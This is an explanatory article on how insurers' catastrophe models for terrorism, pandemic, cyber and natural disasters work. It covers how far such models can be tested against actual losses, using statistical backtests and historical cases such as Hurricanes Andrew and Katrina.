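# Terrorism, pandemic and cyber catastrophe models compared with actual losses

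## What does a catastrophe model claim?

A catastrophe model is a computer model that simulates many possible disasters and estimates the chance and size of the resulting losses. Insurers use the results to set prices and to decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. Most kinds of insurance don't need such a model. A motor insurer, for example, sees thousands of collisions a year and can estimate next year's claims from recent ones, but great hurricanes and earthquakes are too rare for that. According to *Catastrophe Models (Property)* (2024), from the association of US state insurance regulators (NAIC), the first models appeared in the 1980s. Insurers adopted them after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, which cost the industry $20 billion and left several companies insolvent. Modelers have since extended the method to terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks,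 where there are far fewer past losses to learn from.

People who build and teach these models tend to reject the word "forecast". *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025), a training text from the Financial Protection Forum, says that the models simulate tens or hundreds of thousands of plausible events and do not predict the future. A model gives a probability for each size of loss, which makes it hard to check. If it gives a terrible year a 1% chance, one such year does not refute it, and a decade of low losses does little to confirm it.

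### From a simulated storm to an insurer's bill

The modeler begins with the event set, a list of simulated disasters, each with a yearly frequency. *Modelling methodology*, from Oasis LMF, a non-profit that supplies modeling software, describes a typical model in which the list covers 10,000 simulated years. Each is a version of a year under present conditions, not a re-creation of a past year. To save computing time, modelers often merge events that are nearly alike and combine their probabilities.

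Hurricane frequencies come from weather records and physics, while terrorism frequencies have come largely from expert judgment. Seaquist (2002), in *New Developments in Modeling of Catastrophic Events*, presented a terrorism model from the firm AIR Worldwide that replaced storm tracks with a database of landmarks. A panel of experts judged how often each terrorist group would attack and with what weapons. The later steps followed the same order as in a natural disaster model.

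Next, the model calculates how intense each event is at every place it affects. For a windstorm, the usual measure is the strongest three-second gust. The software moves the storm forward in steps of perhaps 15 minutes, adjusts for hills and rough ground, and stores the highest gust at each point of a grid. Modelers call this map the event's footprint.

The model then lays the footprint over the exposure, meaning the insured property, people and income that the event could damage. A damage function uses a building's construction, age, height and use to convert the gust there into an average damage ratio, the share of the building's replacement value that the owner would lose. Neighboring houses in the same wind can suffer very different damage for reasons no model captures, so the software draws the ratio at random from a spread of outcomes around that average. The exposure data can also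 be rough. If an insurer knows only the total value it covers in a district, the modeler has to assume how that value is spread over individual points.

The terms of the insurance policies then determine how much of the damage the insurer pays. *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) lists the main ones: the deductible, which the policyholder bears; the limit, the most the insurer will pay; and the attachment point, the loss at which a layer of insurance or reinsurance starts to respond. If a gust destroys 5% of the value of a $400,000 house, the damage is $20,000, and with a $5,000 deductible the insurer pays $15,000. If 10,000 such houses suffer the same damage, the insurer owes $150 million, and a reinsurance contract that attaches at $100 million reduces its share to $100 million. The software applies these terms to each simulated loss separately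 because the insurer pays nothing on losses below the deductible, which a calculation on averages would miss.

Repeating this for every event and policy produces an event loss table, which lists each event with its frequency and loss. Everything an insurer takes from the model comes from this table.

### Average annual loss, return period and the two curves

The simplest summary of a catastrophe model's output is the average annual loss (AAL), the modeled loss per year averaged over a very long period. Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, calculate it by multiplying each event's yearly rate by its average loss and adding up the products.

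A return period is the inverse of a yearly probability. A 1-in-100-year loss has a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded in any given year, including the year after it last happened. If years are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in 100 years is about 63%.

An exceedance curve gives the yearly chance that losses exceed each amount. The occurrence curve covers the largest single event in a year, while the aggregate curve covers the year's total. Homer and Li warn that people often confuse the two. They add that the common phrase "probable maximum loss" can refer to either curve, or to somebody's intuitive notion of a large loss.

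An invented event set with three independent entries shows how these numbers behave. One event costs insurers $1 billion and has a 1-in-10 chance each year. Another costs $10 billion at 1 in 50, and the last costs $100 billion at 1 in 500. Each can happen at most once a year. The AAL is

0.1 × $1 billion + 0.02 × $10 billion + 0.002 × $100 billion = $0.5 billion.

No year ever costs $0.5 billion. The chance that all three events stay away is 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.998, so about 88% of years have no loss at all, and the remaining 12% cost at least twice the average. The $100 billion event supplies two-fifths of the AAL, although most people would never live through one. (Modelers usually work with event rates, which allow an event to strike twice in a year. The documentation of the actuarial software Aggregate gives the conversion to a yearly probability, 1 − e^(−rate), and for rare events the difference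 is slight. Here it would move the share of loss-free years from 88.0% to 88.5%.)

| Loss of at least | Chance that the largest event reaches it | Chance that the year's total reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 12.0% (1 in 8) | 12.0% (1 in 8) |
| $10 billion | 2.2% (1 in 46) | 2.2% (1 in 46) |
| $11 billion | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 0.4% (1 in 250) |
| $100 billion | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 0.2% (1 in 500) |

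The chance that a year's losses reach $10 billion is about 1 in 46, slightly higher than the 1 in 50 chance of the $10 billion event, because the $100 billion event would also push losses past that amount. The curves differ at $11 billion because the two smaller events together can produce that total, but only the $100 billion event can reach it alone. Homer and Li show that the curves are identical exactly when two events never fall in the same year, and close when two events in one year are very unlikely. The choice of curve may therefore hardly matter for terrorism, but it matters a good deal for hurricanes or thunderstorms.

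Real model output has the same lopsided shape. In a ten-year illustration from AIR Worldwide (2013), the AAL is $36 million, but losses fall below it in seven of the years, including two with no hurricane loss. Verisk, the modeling firm that now owns AIR, puts the global insured AAL from natural catastrophes at $171 billion in its *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026). On the report's aggregate curve, annual insured losses have a 5% chance of exceeding $309 billion, a 1% chance of exceeding $477 billion and a 0.4% chance of exceeding $606 billion.

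Average losses from different regions can be added together, but this doesn't work for points on a loss curve, such as the 1-in-100-year loss. Verisk's 1-in-100-year losses for its five world regions sum to $694 billion, more than the $477 billion for the whole world, because the regions seldom have their worst years together. Adding up published 1-in-100 figures for separate perils usually overstates the combined risk for the same reason.

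### Scenarios without probabilities

A deterministic scenario specifies one disaster and estimates the loss, without estimating how often such a disaster would occur. The US Treasury collects such estimates for its terrorism backstop, a government promise to pay part of the losses above a set level. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives estimates from larger US insurers, foreign insurers and captives (insurers that a firm sets up to cover its own risks). Projected payments by these insurers, their reinsurers and the government total about $1.5 billion for an attack in Newark, New Jersey, and about $14.6 billion for a combined physical and cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia. Most of the Ashburn total is for cyber losses.

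Neither figure has a probability attached, so a year without an attack on Ashburn is not evidence for or against the estimate. Only an attack much like the imagined one could test it, and that would test only the size of the loss.

The same office also ran a probabilistic exercise, in which frequencies do matter. It applied a commercial cyber model to a portfolio built from the data of 61 insurers and simulated a self-spreading ransomware worm 10,000 times. The AAL was $238.9 million. The loss was zero at return periods of 20 and 50 years, $3.29 billion at 100 years and $49.21 billion at 1,000 years. At least 98% of the simulated years therefore had no loss from the worm, and an insurer that tracked its claims for a working lifetime would probably have no such loss to compare with the AAL. The 1,000-year figure depends on roughly the ten worst results out of 10,000. Running the simulation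 longer would make that figure more stable but would add no evidence about how often such worms appear. The office also left out policy exclusions and reinsurance, so the results are a poor guide to what insurers would finally pay.

In its guidance for 2026, the insurance market Lloyd's asks its syndicates for average, 1-in-30 and 1-in-200 losses, and also for losses under a set of Realistic Disaster Scenarios. A backtest, which compares earlier projections with what later happened, has to treat these two kinds of figure differently, because saying that a model included a similar scenario is a much weaker claim than saying that it gave the loss a 1-in-100 chance.

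### Four kinds of error

If the true AAL in the three-event example is $0.7 billion and the model's estimate is $0.5 billion, at least four different mistakes could have produced the gap.

The model may have the frequency wrong. If the $10 billion event happens once every 25 years on average rather than once every 50, the true AAL is $0.7 billion. A modeler could detect this error only by counting events, and the count of rare events stays near zero for a long time.

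The model may instead have the right frequency but too small a loss. If an event modeled at $10 billion actually costs $20 billion, the AAL also comes to $0.7 billion. The damage functions may overstate the strength of buildings, or property values may be out of date. Repair costs also rise after a big disaster, when many owners need contractors at the same time. Verisk's models now include this effect, known as demand surge, and it accounts for about a tenth of the firm's global AAL. A size error is the easiest of the four to detect, since one well-documented event may be enough.

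The event set may omit a whole type of event. If the omitted event costs $20 billion and occurs once in 100 years, the true AAL is again $0.7 billion, but the gap cannot be seen in the model's output because an absent event contributes nothing to it. According to slides from an annual meeting of New York actuaries, CAGNY (2020), the models are not meant to include every possible event, and each new disaster reveals a "missing" component, which modelers add later if enough of them agree. Of the three terrorism models that Mitchell and Silke compared, only one simulates shootings. Verisk reports that its models cover the kinds of catastrophe behind 94% of worldwide insured losses from 2016 through 2025. That is reassuring about familiar perils, but the percentage does not measure coverage of types of disaster that did not occur in those ten years.

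The last mistake, a coverage error, is to misjudge what the contracts cover. Suppose the $10 billion event does $30 billion of damage, and the modeler assumed that policies exclude the other $20 billion. If a court rules that half of the excluded damage is covered, insurers pay $20 billion, even though the model was right about both the event and the damage. Coverage errors often involve silent cover, which is cover for a peril that a policy neither names nor excludes.

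According to Carrier Management (2014), a guide from the Association of British Insurers traced "non-modeled risk" to four sources: regions and perils without a model, secondary effects such as flooding after a storm, unmodeled lines of business, and coverages that models do not consider. Missing perils and secondary effects leave gaps in the event set or the damage calculation. Unmodeled lines of business and coverages lead to coverage errors. Frequency error is not on the list, since it can affect a peril that the model covers in full.

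The size error and the coverage error above look identical in insurers' accounts, because in both cases insurers paid $20 billion where the model had $10 billion. Errors can also cancel. If the true event costs $20 billion and happens once in 100 years, a model that has it costing $10 billion once in 50 years gets the right AAL from the wrong size and frequency. A good match between modeled and actual totals is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. To separate the errors, analysts need to know what happened, how much damage it did and which policies paid.

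### Insured loss and economic loss

Telling a size error from a coverage error requires both the economic loss, which is all the damage, insured or not, and the insured loss, which is the part that insurers pay. Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026) estimates that the year's natural catastrophes caused $220 billion in economic losses, of which $107 billion was insured. The insured loss was 37% below Verisk's insured average annual loss (AAL) of $171 billion, which makes 2025 a mild year. Comparing the economic loss with the insured AAL by mistake would put the same year 29% above average. The economic loss should be compared with Verisk's economic AAL, which is more than $450 billion.

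No standard factor converts between economic and insured losses. Verisk estimates that insurers cover about 53% of natural catastrophe losses in North America and 14% in Asia. The gap can be far wider for cyber losses. For the 2017 ransomware worm WannaCry, the Federal Insurance Office cites estimates of $4 billion in economic losses and $60 million in insured losses, or about 1.5% of the total.

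Two figures with the same label may not cover the same losses. Swiss Re Institute excludes liability and life insurance from its insured losses, and acknowledges that this understates the cost of man-made disasters. The Federal Insurance Office cites an estimate that liability claims made up 12% of the losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001. Swiss Re Institute also counts insured losses before reinsurance, whereas an insurer may report only what it paid after its reinsurers had contributed. Swiss Re Institute's economic losses exclude the lost earnings of suppliers to damaged firms, and it advises readers to treat economic loss totals as orders of magnitude because publishers estimate them in very different ways.

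## How much can a short loss history prove?

An analyst who has matched the right loss figures to the right model output still has very little data. Users of terrorism and cyber models may wait decades for a single event large enough to matter, and until then their only evidence is the years without one.

### What an empty record rules out

The usual starting point is the Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is r per year, the chance of no event in T years is exp(−rT). At a rate of 0.01 a year, the chance of ten years without an event is exp(−0.1), or about 90%.

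The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate after a period T without losses. Since exp(−3) is just under 5%, any rate above 3/T would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one event, so statisticians take 3/T as the 95% upper limit. Drug safety specialists use the same arithmetic. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as the "rule of 3", under which the risk of a side effect could still be as high as 3/n if none of n patients in a trial suffers it.

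AIR presented its terrorism model in 2002, so a model of that age would have a record of 23 full years, from 2003 through 2025. If a type of attack never happened in that time, the upper limit on its rate is 3/23, or about 0.13 a year (1 in 8), and any lower rate remains plausible. The table shows how likely 23 years without an event would be if the modeled rate were correct, and how long a record without events would have to be before an analyst could reject that rate as too high.

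| Modeled rate per year | Chance of no event in 23 years | Loss-free years needed to reject the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 30 |
| 1 in 25 | 40% | 75 |
| 1 in 50 | 63% | 150 |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 300 |
| 1 in 200 | 89% | 600 |

The middle column can also help compare rival models. The chance of an empty record is 63% if the true rate is 1 in 50 and 10% if it is 1 in 10, so an empty record favors the lower rate by about 6 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would end up about 86% confident in the 1-in-50 rate, but someone with strong reasons to expect frequent attacks could still favor the 1-in-10 rate. Lower rates are even harder to distinguish. An empty record favors 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100 by only about 1.2 to 1, although the choice changes the event's contribution to the average annual loss by a factor of ten.

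The 95% level is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula for other levels in small medical trials. For a Poisson rate, the choice of level changes the upper limit considerably. After 23 years without an event, the limit is about 1 in 10 at 90% confidence and 1 in 5 at 99%. A Bayesian analyst can work without a fixed level but needs a prior estimate, which largely determines the result when there is so little data. If the prior carries as much weight as one event in 100 years of observation, the 23 years without an event lower the estimated rate only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 123.

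A single event in the record gives only a rough estimate of how often such events occur. At 95% confidence, one event in 23 years is compatible with any annual rate from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 4. One event can still discredit a very low rate. If a model puts the annual probability at 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing an event within 23 years is only 2.3%. But this reasoning assumes that the analyst chose the model before the event.

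### Judging only the perils that struck

After a disaster, people look up the model for that peril and ask why it gave the event such a low probability. They rarely examine the models for perils that haven't caused a recent disaster.

Suppose modelers have correctly modeled ten independent perils, each with one catastrophic event at a rate of 1 in 200 per year. For any one peril, the chance of the event in 23 years is about 11%. For all ten together, the yearly rate is 0.05, so the chance of at least one event in that time is 1 − exp(−0.05 × 23), or about 68%. At least one model will therefore probably appear to have underestimated its peril, even though all ten are correct.

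A formal test does not remove the problem. At a rate of 1 in 500, an event within 23 years has a 4.5% chance, low enough for a conventional test to reject the model. With ten such perils, the chance of at least one event is 37%, and an analyst who tests only the peril that struck will reject a correct model every time this happens. A fairer test counts events across all ten perils. If each peril instead has a rate of 1 in 200, the expected number of events in 23 years is 1.15, and four events would be needed to reject the set of models at the 5% level. Even this test omits any peril that nobody has modelled.

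Seismologists have met the same problem with earthquake hazard maps, which show how strong a shaking to expect at a given return period. In *Probabilities and Fallacies*, Iervolino (2013) used the 2012 earthquake in Emilia, Italy, to argue that reading off a map how rare the recorded shaking was supposed to be can mislead, unless the reader takes the map's probabilistic nature into account. EARTH Magazine's *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work* lists three possible reasons for a mismatch between a map and the actual shaking: a deficient method, wrong inputs to a sound method, or bad luck. One earthquake seldom settles which it was, though this caution applies more to errors of frequency than to errors of size.

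### Counting exceedances

Much of the mathematics of backtesting comes from banking, where data arrive daily. A bank's 1% value-at-risk is the trading loss it should exceed on only 1% of days, so it resembles a 1-in-100-year loss, but counted in days. In *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, Kupiec (1995) developed a standard test of whether a bank's losses exceed this figure too often or too seldom.

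Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, gives the formula. If the model's exceedance probability is p, and losses exceed the stated level in x of T periods, the observed share is q = x/T and the test statistic is

2 ln[ ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^(T − x) × (q/p)^x ].

The statistic is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. In large samples, a value above about 3.84 rejects the model at the 5% level. Suppose an insurer's yearly losses exceeded the modeled 1-in-10 level in five of 23 years, more than twice the expected 2.3. The statistic is 2.7, so the test does not reject the model. With six such years out of 23, the statistic would be 4.8 and the test would reject it.

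Such a test has low power, so it often fails to reject a wrong model. Campbell reports Kupiec's result for a bank that understates its risk by labeling a loss with a 3% chance as its 1% value-at-risk. The test detects the understatement only 65% of the time with one year of daily data, and about 90% of the time with two years. A catastrophe model would make the same error if its "1-in-100" loss really had a 1-in-33 chance. An insurer with one loss total per year would need about 255 years of data for a 65% chance of detecting the error, and twice as long for a chance of about 90%.

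Lopez, in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated 250-day records from known distributions and tested a range of wrong models against them. The power of the tests varied widely, but it was below 75% in most cases and often below 50%. The most relevant case for catastrophes is a true distribution with fat tails, where extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution allows. When the model assumed a normal distribution with the same variance, the exceedance test caught the mistake in only 10.8% of simulations. Lopez also tried a score that reflects the size of each exceedance as well as its occurrence. In the same case, this score ranked the true model above the wrong one in 97.4% of simulations, against 69.8% for a plain count. The size of exceedances clearly adds information, but the score can use it only if some exceedances occur.

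The loss history used to test a catastrophe model may contain no exceedances, meaning losses above the modelled threshold. Campbell points out that Kupiec's formula is then undefined, because it contains the logarithm of zero, and suggests a simpler statistic for that case. Banks occasionally have this problem, but an insurer testing a correct 1-in-100 loss over 23 years would have it about 79% of the time.

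### Using the whole distribution

An exceedance count records only whether each year's loss exceeded a threshold. *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models* (Berkowitz, 1998) uses the full forecast distribution instead. For each period, the analyst finds the actual loss's percentile in that period's forecast, a step called the probability integral transform. If the forecasts are right, the percentiles are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 1 would mean that large losses occur more often than forecast.

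One earlier test of whether the percentiles were evenly spread needed about 1,000 observations. Berkowitz converted the percentiles into values that should follow a standard normal distribution if the model is correct, so he could test their mean, variance and independence with as few as 100 observations. He also showed that a rival method, which checks only whether the percentiles center on 0.5, can't detect the flaw in a symmetric model that has the right average but misses fat tails.

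A hundred observations of annual losses still take a century to collect. Converting each year's loss to its percentile in the model's distribution also works poorly for perils that cause no loss in most years. In the Federal Insurance Office's worm simulation, for example, a year without a loss could belong anywhere in the bottom 98% of the distribution, so its percentile adds almost nothing to a simple count of years with losses. The method works better for perils such as thunderstorms that cost insurers something every year. Even then it mostly tests ordinary years, and a model can be right about those and badly wrong about the 1-in-200 loss. Berkowitz offers a version that tests only the tail, but it requires observed losses in the tail.

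### Pooling perils and regions

An analyst can also gather more data by observing many places at once. Ten regions observed for 23 years give 230 region-years, and if none of them had an event, the upper limit on the average rate falls from 1 in 8 to about 1 in 77. This assumes the regions are independent. If one event would strike all ten together, as a computer worm might, the data amount to only 23 years of evidence.

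Earthquake researchers have taken this approach further than most. Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito tested hazard models with observations from many sites. *The effect of stochastic dependence of observations on hazard validation studies* (Iervolino and Giorgio, 2015) examines how such tests are affected when observations are dependent, as they are when one earthquake shakes many recording stations. The conference volume *Atti del 42° Convegno Nazionale* (2024) describes two regional tests of three authoritative hazard studies for Italy. One test compared the studies' maps with about fifty years of continuous monitoring across the country and found that the maps, which had seemed to compete, were hardly distinguishable. Italy has a dense network of instruments and frequent earthquakes, so terrorism and cyber modelers are unlikely to do better with their pooled records.

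Pooling also hides offsetting errors. If a modeler sets the terrorism rate at twice its true value and the pandemic rate at half, the combined count may still be close to the model's prediction, but the model would understate the risk to an insurer with a large life business and little property.

### Past events and separate components

Modelers can test a model without waiting for new disasters by running a past one through it and comparing the results with what happened. Lai (2022), writing for Verisk, describes such tests of the firm's US terrorism model. The model closely matched the blast pressures observed at different distances in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and the damage to the targeted building. It also reproduced the reported monetary losses from that bombing and from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. For the 2020 Beirut explosion, which was larger than any conventional weapon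 in the software, Verisk assumed a uniform grid of two-story concrete apartment buildings and found that the extent and severity of the modeled damage agreed well with observations.

These tests are useful for checking the size of modeled losses, but they start from a given explosion, so they provide no evidence about how often such attacks happen. Lai notes that users can adjust the attack frequency themselves. The older bombings were also public knowledge long before Verisk updated the model, and it is easier to reproduce a loss the modelers already know than to estimate an unknown one correctly. Verisk also compared its output with scenario losses from Lloyd's and the Federal Insurance Office, but these are estimates too.

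Verisk also tests the model's components separately, using experiments, engineering studies and past events. Engineers can measure a blast without waiting for an attack, and Woo (2005), in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, argues that once the weapon and target are given, estimating the loss is a technical problem much like estimating losses from natural hazards. Testing components separately also helps modelers locate an error, which they can't do by comparing total losses. But the components with the best tests may not be the ones that matter most. If a modeler knows the damage from a bomb to within 20% but the frequency of bombings only to within a factor of ten, the average annual loss is still uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

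### Counting near misses

Gordon Woo, a catastrophe risk expert at the modeling firm RMS, has proposed using disasters that nearly happened to learn about frequency. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2018) treats history as one of many outcomes that chance could have produced. For each past event, the analyst lists the losses that might have followed and gives each a probability. This turns a record with few actual losses into a much larger table of possible ones, which an insurer can compare with its model's loss curve.

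The volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat is perhaps the clearest example. Before 1995, its last eruption was in 1630, the only one listed in a standard catalog, but it had shown signs of unrest in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s. Woo multiplies the frequency of unrest by the chance that unrest leads to an eruption to get a baseline rate of about 1% a year. Counting one eruption in the 365 years before 1995 would give less than 0.3%. With three episodes of unrest in a century, Woo's rate implies that each had roughly a one-in-three chance of leading to an eruption. The volcano erupted in 1995 and destroyed the island's capital two years later.

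For terrorism, the near misses are failed and foiled plots. Woo estimates the chance that the authorities in Western countries stop a plot from the number of people in it, since each additional member gives them another chance to find it. His estimates are 26% for a lone attacker, 60% for a cell of three and 95% for a cell of ten. By this method, the 2006 plot to blow up as many as seven transatlantic aircraft with liquid explosives had about an 8% chance of success. An analyst could get much more information from similar plots by counting each as 0.08 of an attack instead of zero, so that a dozen would add up to about one attack.

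This method is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. The interdiction figures come from Woo's analysis of terrorist networks. If the aircraft plot had a 2% chance of succeeding, a dozen like it would produce about a quarter of an attack on average. The chance that unrest on Montserrat would lead to an eruption is also a judgment, and Woo published this calculation after the eruption. In *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk*, Woo and Johnson argue that the world would have been better prepared for COVID-19 if people had considered in 2015 how the MERS coronavirus outbreak could have been worse. They may be right, but it is easier to pick the relevant near miss after the disaster has happened.

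Searching only for worse outcomes introduces a further bias. Woo (2019), in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, looks for ways past events could have turned out worse, but some actual disasters could just as well have failed or done less damage. If an analyst counts each foiled plot as 0.08 of an attack and each successful one as a full attack, the estimated rate will be too high. To avoid this, the analyst would also have to give the successes a probability below one.

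Near misses may be more useful for finding gaps in the event set than for estimating rates. In 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, after maintenance work cut the power to its control system. Woo points out that a cyberattack on the control system might have had the same effect. A modeler could add this type of event, which no statistical test of past losses would have revealed because it had never caused one.

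### Changing models, changing threats

All of these tests depend on the model staying fixed, but vendors revise their models, often because of the event that would have tested them. A 23-year record may therefore cover a dozen versions, each in use for only a year or two. The newest version will usually fit past losses well because its builders knew about them. A proper backtest needs the old output, with its date, and the insured portfolio it applied to.

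Portfolios change too. If an insurer doubles its business in a city, last decade's losses understate what the same events would cost today. An analyst can adjust for the number and value of buildings with reasonable accuracy, but changes in security, software and policy wording are harder to correct for.

The threat may also change from year to year, in which case the Poisson formula must use the sum of the yearly rates instead of rT. Twenty-three years without an event limit that sum to about 3, whichever years contributed most to it. If only the last five years resemble present conditions, the upper limit on today's rate is 3/5 a year, or more than one event every two years. Woo argued in a 2005 paper that large terrorist attacks do not follow a Poisson process, because governments tighten security after each one. He considers three or more major attacks at separate times in one year extremely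 unlikely, while nothing comparable prevents a fourth hurricane. A quiet period after an attack may thus reflect temporary precautions, which makes it weaker evidence of the rate once they lapse.

Outsiders also have trouble accessing the evidence. In the Verisk exercise, the firm that sells the model chose the events, ran the tests and reported the results. Nothing suggests that the results are wrong, but a reader cannot tell how many other comparisons the firm might have made. Earthquake scientists have tried a different arrangement. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (Werner, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which modelers submitted eighteen forecasts to a testing center at ETH Zurich. The researchers checked twelve of them against past Italian earthquakes, so this first exercise was also retrospective. But the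 center also held the forecasts for the years ahead, and the modelers could no longer adjust them to fit what happened. Werner and colleagues discuss a remaining trade-off between robust results and the length of the experiment.

### How actuaries validate cyber models

Cyber models combine most of these difficulties. In *Cyber risk within capital models*, a guide for actuaries assessing whether an insurer holds enough capital against cyber losses, Grewal and Cartagena (2024) advise caution with backtesting. Cyber insurance is fairly new, and attackers change their methods so quickly that old claims may be a poor test of current risk, whereas weather risk stays fairly stable from year to year. Insurers may need to reset the parameters of their cyber models annually. Claims records also often have unclear cause codes or categories that changed when insurers moved from silent to affirmative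 cover.

Grewal and Cartagena recommend backtesting for attritional losses (the steady total of ordinary claims) and for individual large claims such as data breaches. But when they wrote, they saw no true cyber catastrophe in the record, and they called estimating such losses a theoretical exercise. They suggest running vendor models against the NotPetya malware attack of 2017 and the SolarWinds software breach of 2020, but warn against relying much on the results.

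They put more weight on other checks. Sensitivity tests vary the assumptions to see which ones most affect the result. Stress tests check whether the model behaves sensibly in an extreme scenario, preferably one designed with security experts. Stability tests check that more simulation would not change the answer. An insurer can also compare its capital with that of competitors. These checks can expose a badly built model, but a model could pass all of them and still have the frequency of a major attack wrong by a factor of ten, because none of them adds evidence about how often such attacks occur.

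Grewal and Cartagena report that cyber vendors' models differ significantly in both average and tail losses, so an insurer's choice of vendor can materially change its capital requirement. Some vendors model catastrophe losses in detail from the bottom up, while others start from market shares until they have better data. Vendors' expert judgments can be opaque, which makes it hard to explain why two models differ or why one vendor's results changed between versions. Their working party interviewed capital teams across the London insurance market and found that most were at a very early stage of gaining confidence in their approach. It advises insurers to form their own view of the risk and be able to justify any adjustment they make to a vendor's figures.

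## How accurate have natural catastrophe models been?

Unlike cyber modelers, hurricane and earthquake modelers work with physics that doesn't change from year to year, and hurricane modelers also have a record of US landfalls going back to 1900. If natural catastrophe models have still been badly wrong at times, models with less data and no physics to rely on are unlikely to do better.

Modelers estimate the cost of a disaster before it happens, using the model's set of simulated events. Within hours or days of the disaster, they run the observed storm track or earthquake shaking through the software and publish an estimate of the insured loss. This later estimate takes the event as given, so it cannot test the model's estimate of how often such events occur.

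### Hurricane Andrew, 1992

When Andrew struck south Florida in August 1992, most insurers did not use a catastrophe model. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016), they did not monitor how much property they covered, and estimated their possible losses from premiums instead. This method understates possible losses when premiums are too low for the risk. Hurricane Hugo had added to insurers' complacency in 1989 by costing them only $4 billion, because its strongest winds hit a thinly populated part of the South Carolina coast. Even after Hugo, the industry believed that the probable maximum loss from a hurricane anywhere on the coast was $7 billion, less than half the $15.5 billion that Andrew cost.

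Within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall in 1992, AIR, which Karen Clark had founded five years earlier to sell a hurricane model, estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. The industry's early guesses were in the mid-single-digit billions, according to Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026). The final loss was 19% above AIR's figure and more than twice the maximum the industry had assumed. AIR's model already included simulated Florida hurricanes that would cost insurers more than $40 billion, according to Churney and Ma (2012), who wrote for AIR. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but the figures suggest that the model was much more accurate than the method it replaced.

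Insurers also underestimated how badly the storm would damage each building. A month after landfall, Prudential quadrupled its estimate of its claims to more than $1 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prudential Boosts Andrew Damage Estimate* (1992), the company explained that hurricanes had generally destroyed at most 30% to 40% of the value of insured properties, but Andrew was averaging 50%.

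In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, Clark (1992) argued that nobody should have treated the storm as a freak event. Its winds were about as strong as Hurricane Hugo's, but it hit Dade County, which had more than half as many people as all of South Carolina, where Hugo struck. She was right that exposure explained much of the difference in losses, although she classed Andrew as Category 4 and the National Hurricane Center later upgraded it to Category 5.

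Hurricane Andrew made at least 11 insurers insolvent, according to official sources. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, counts at least 16 failures during 1992 and 1993. Rating agencies, policymakers and company boards then began to require estimates of catastrophe losses, which insurers could no longer credibly produce from past claims alone.

### Hurricane Katrina, 2005

By 2005 most large insurers had models, and the modeling firms had a system for publishing loss estimates after each storm. Within hours of Hurricane Katrina's landfall in Louisiana on August 29, AIR Worldwide (2005) estimated the insured loss at $12 billion to $26 billion, and the next day it narrowed the range to $18 billion to $25 billion. Its main competitor, RMS, first estimated $10 billion to $25 billion. Insurance Journal's *RMS Revises Hurricane Katrina Loss Estimate to $20-$35 Billion* (2005)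 reports that RMS raised its estimate within days, after surveys of wind and surge damage, and treated the flooding of New Orleans as a separate event. On September 10 RMS raised its estimate again, to as much as $60 billion.

Property Claim Services, which compiles the US industry's loss totals, first estimated Katrina's insured loss at $34.4 billion, a figure published on October 4 in ISO's *Preliminary Estimate Puts Insured Losses From Hurricane Katrina at $34.4 Billion* (2005). The reinsurer Munich Re later put the privately insured loss at $45 billion, as quoted in Nacif's *The final blow*. Even the top of AIR's narrowed range was about $9 billion below the first total and $20 billion below the second.

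AIR's final estimate, on September 28, was $26.1 billion, including the flood. That is 24% below the Property Claim Services figure published six days later and 42% below Munich Re's. The figures may differ partly because AIR models onshore property and the storm also damaged oil platforms. In Verisk's *Through the Eye of the Storm*, written twenty years later, company veterans recall that their improvised flood map came within 5% of the loss estimates from Property Claim Services. This is hard to reconcile with the $26.1 billion in AIR's archive, unless the 5% refers only to flood losses.

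Katrina exposed several weaknesses in the models, most obviously in how they handled water. Clark told Carrier Management (2015) that the storm surge models were inadequate and did not allow for breaches in the levees around New Orleans. AIR's model included surge but not inland flooding, because most insurers did not cover it (*How Did Catastrophe Models Weather Katrina?*, Insurance Journal, 2005). After the storm, AIR estimated the total damage from surge and flood, insured or not, at $43.9 billion. Lalonde's slides, *Modeling Lessons Learned From the 2005 Hurricanes* (2006), attribute $22.6 billion of that, about half, to the New Orleans flood, a type of event that the model left out.

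People had also misjudged the surge along the Mississippi coast, where many residents regarded Hurricane Camille, a Category 5 storm in 1969, as the worst case. Katrina was weaker at landfall but much larger, and it pushed the sea higher. Ellingson (2007), in *Storm Surge, Katrina and Super Cats*, a presentation for RMS, points out that hurricane categories depend on wind speed, but surge also depends on the storm's size. In Mississippi 235 people drowned, and some residents had stayed in houses outside any official flood zone.

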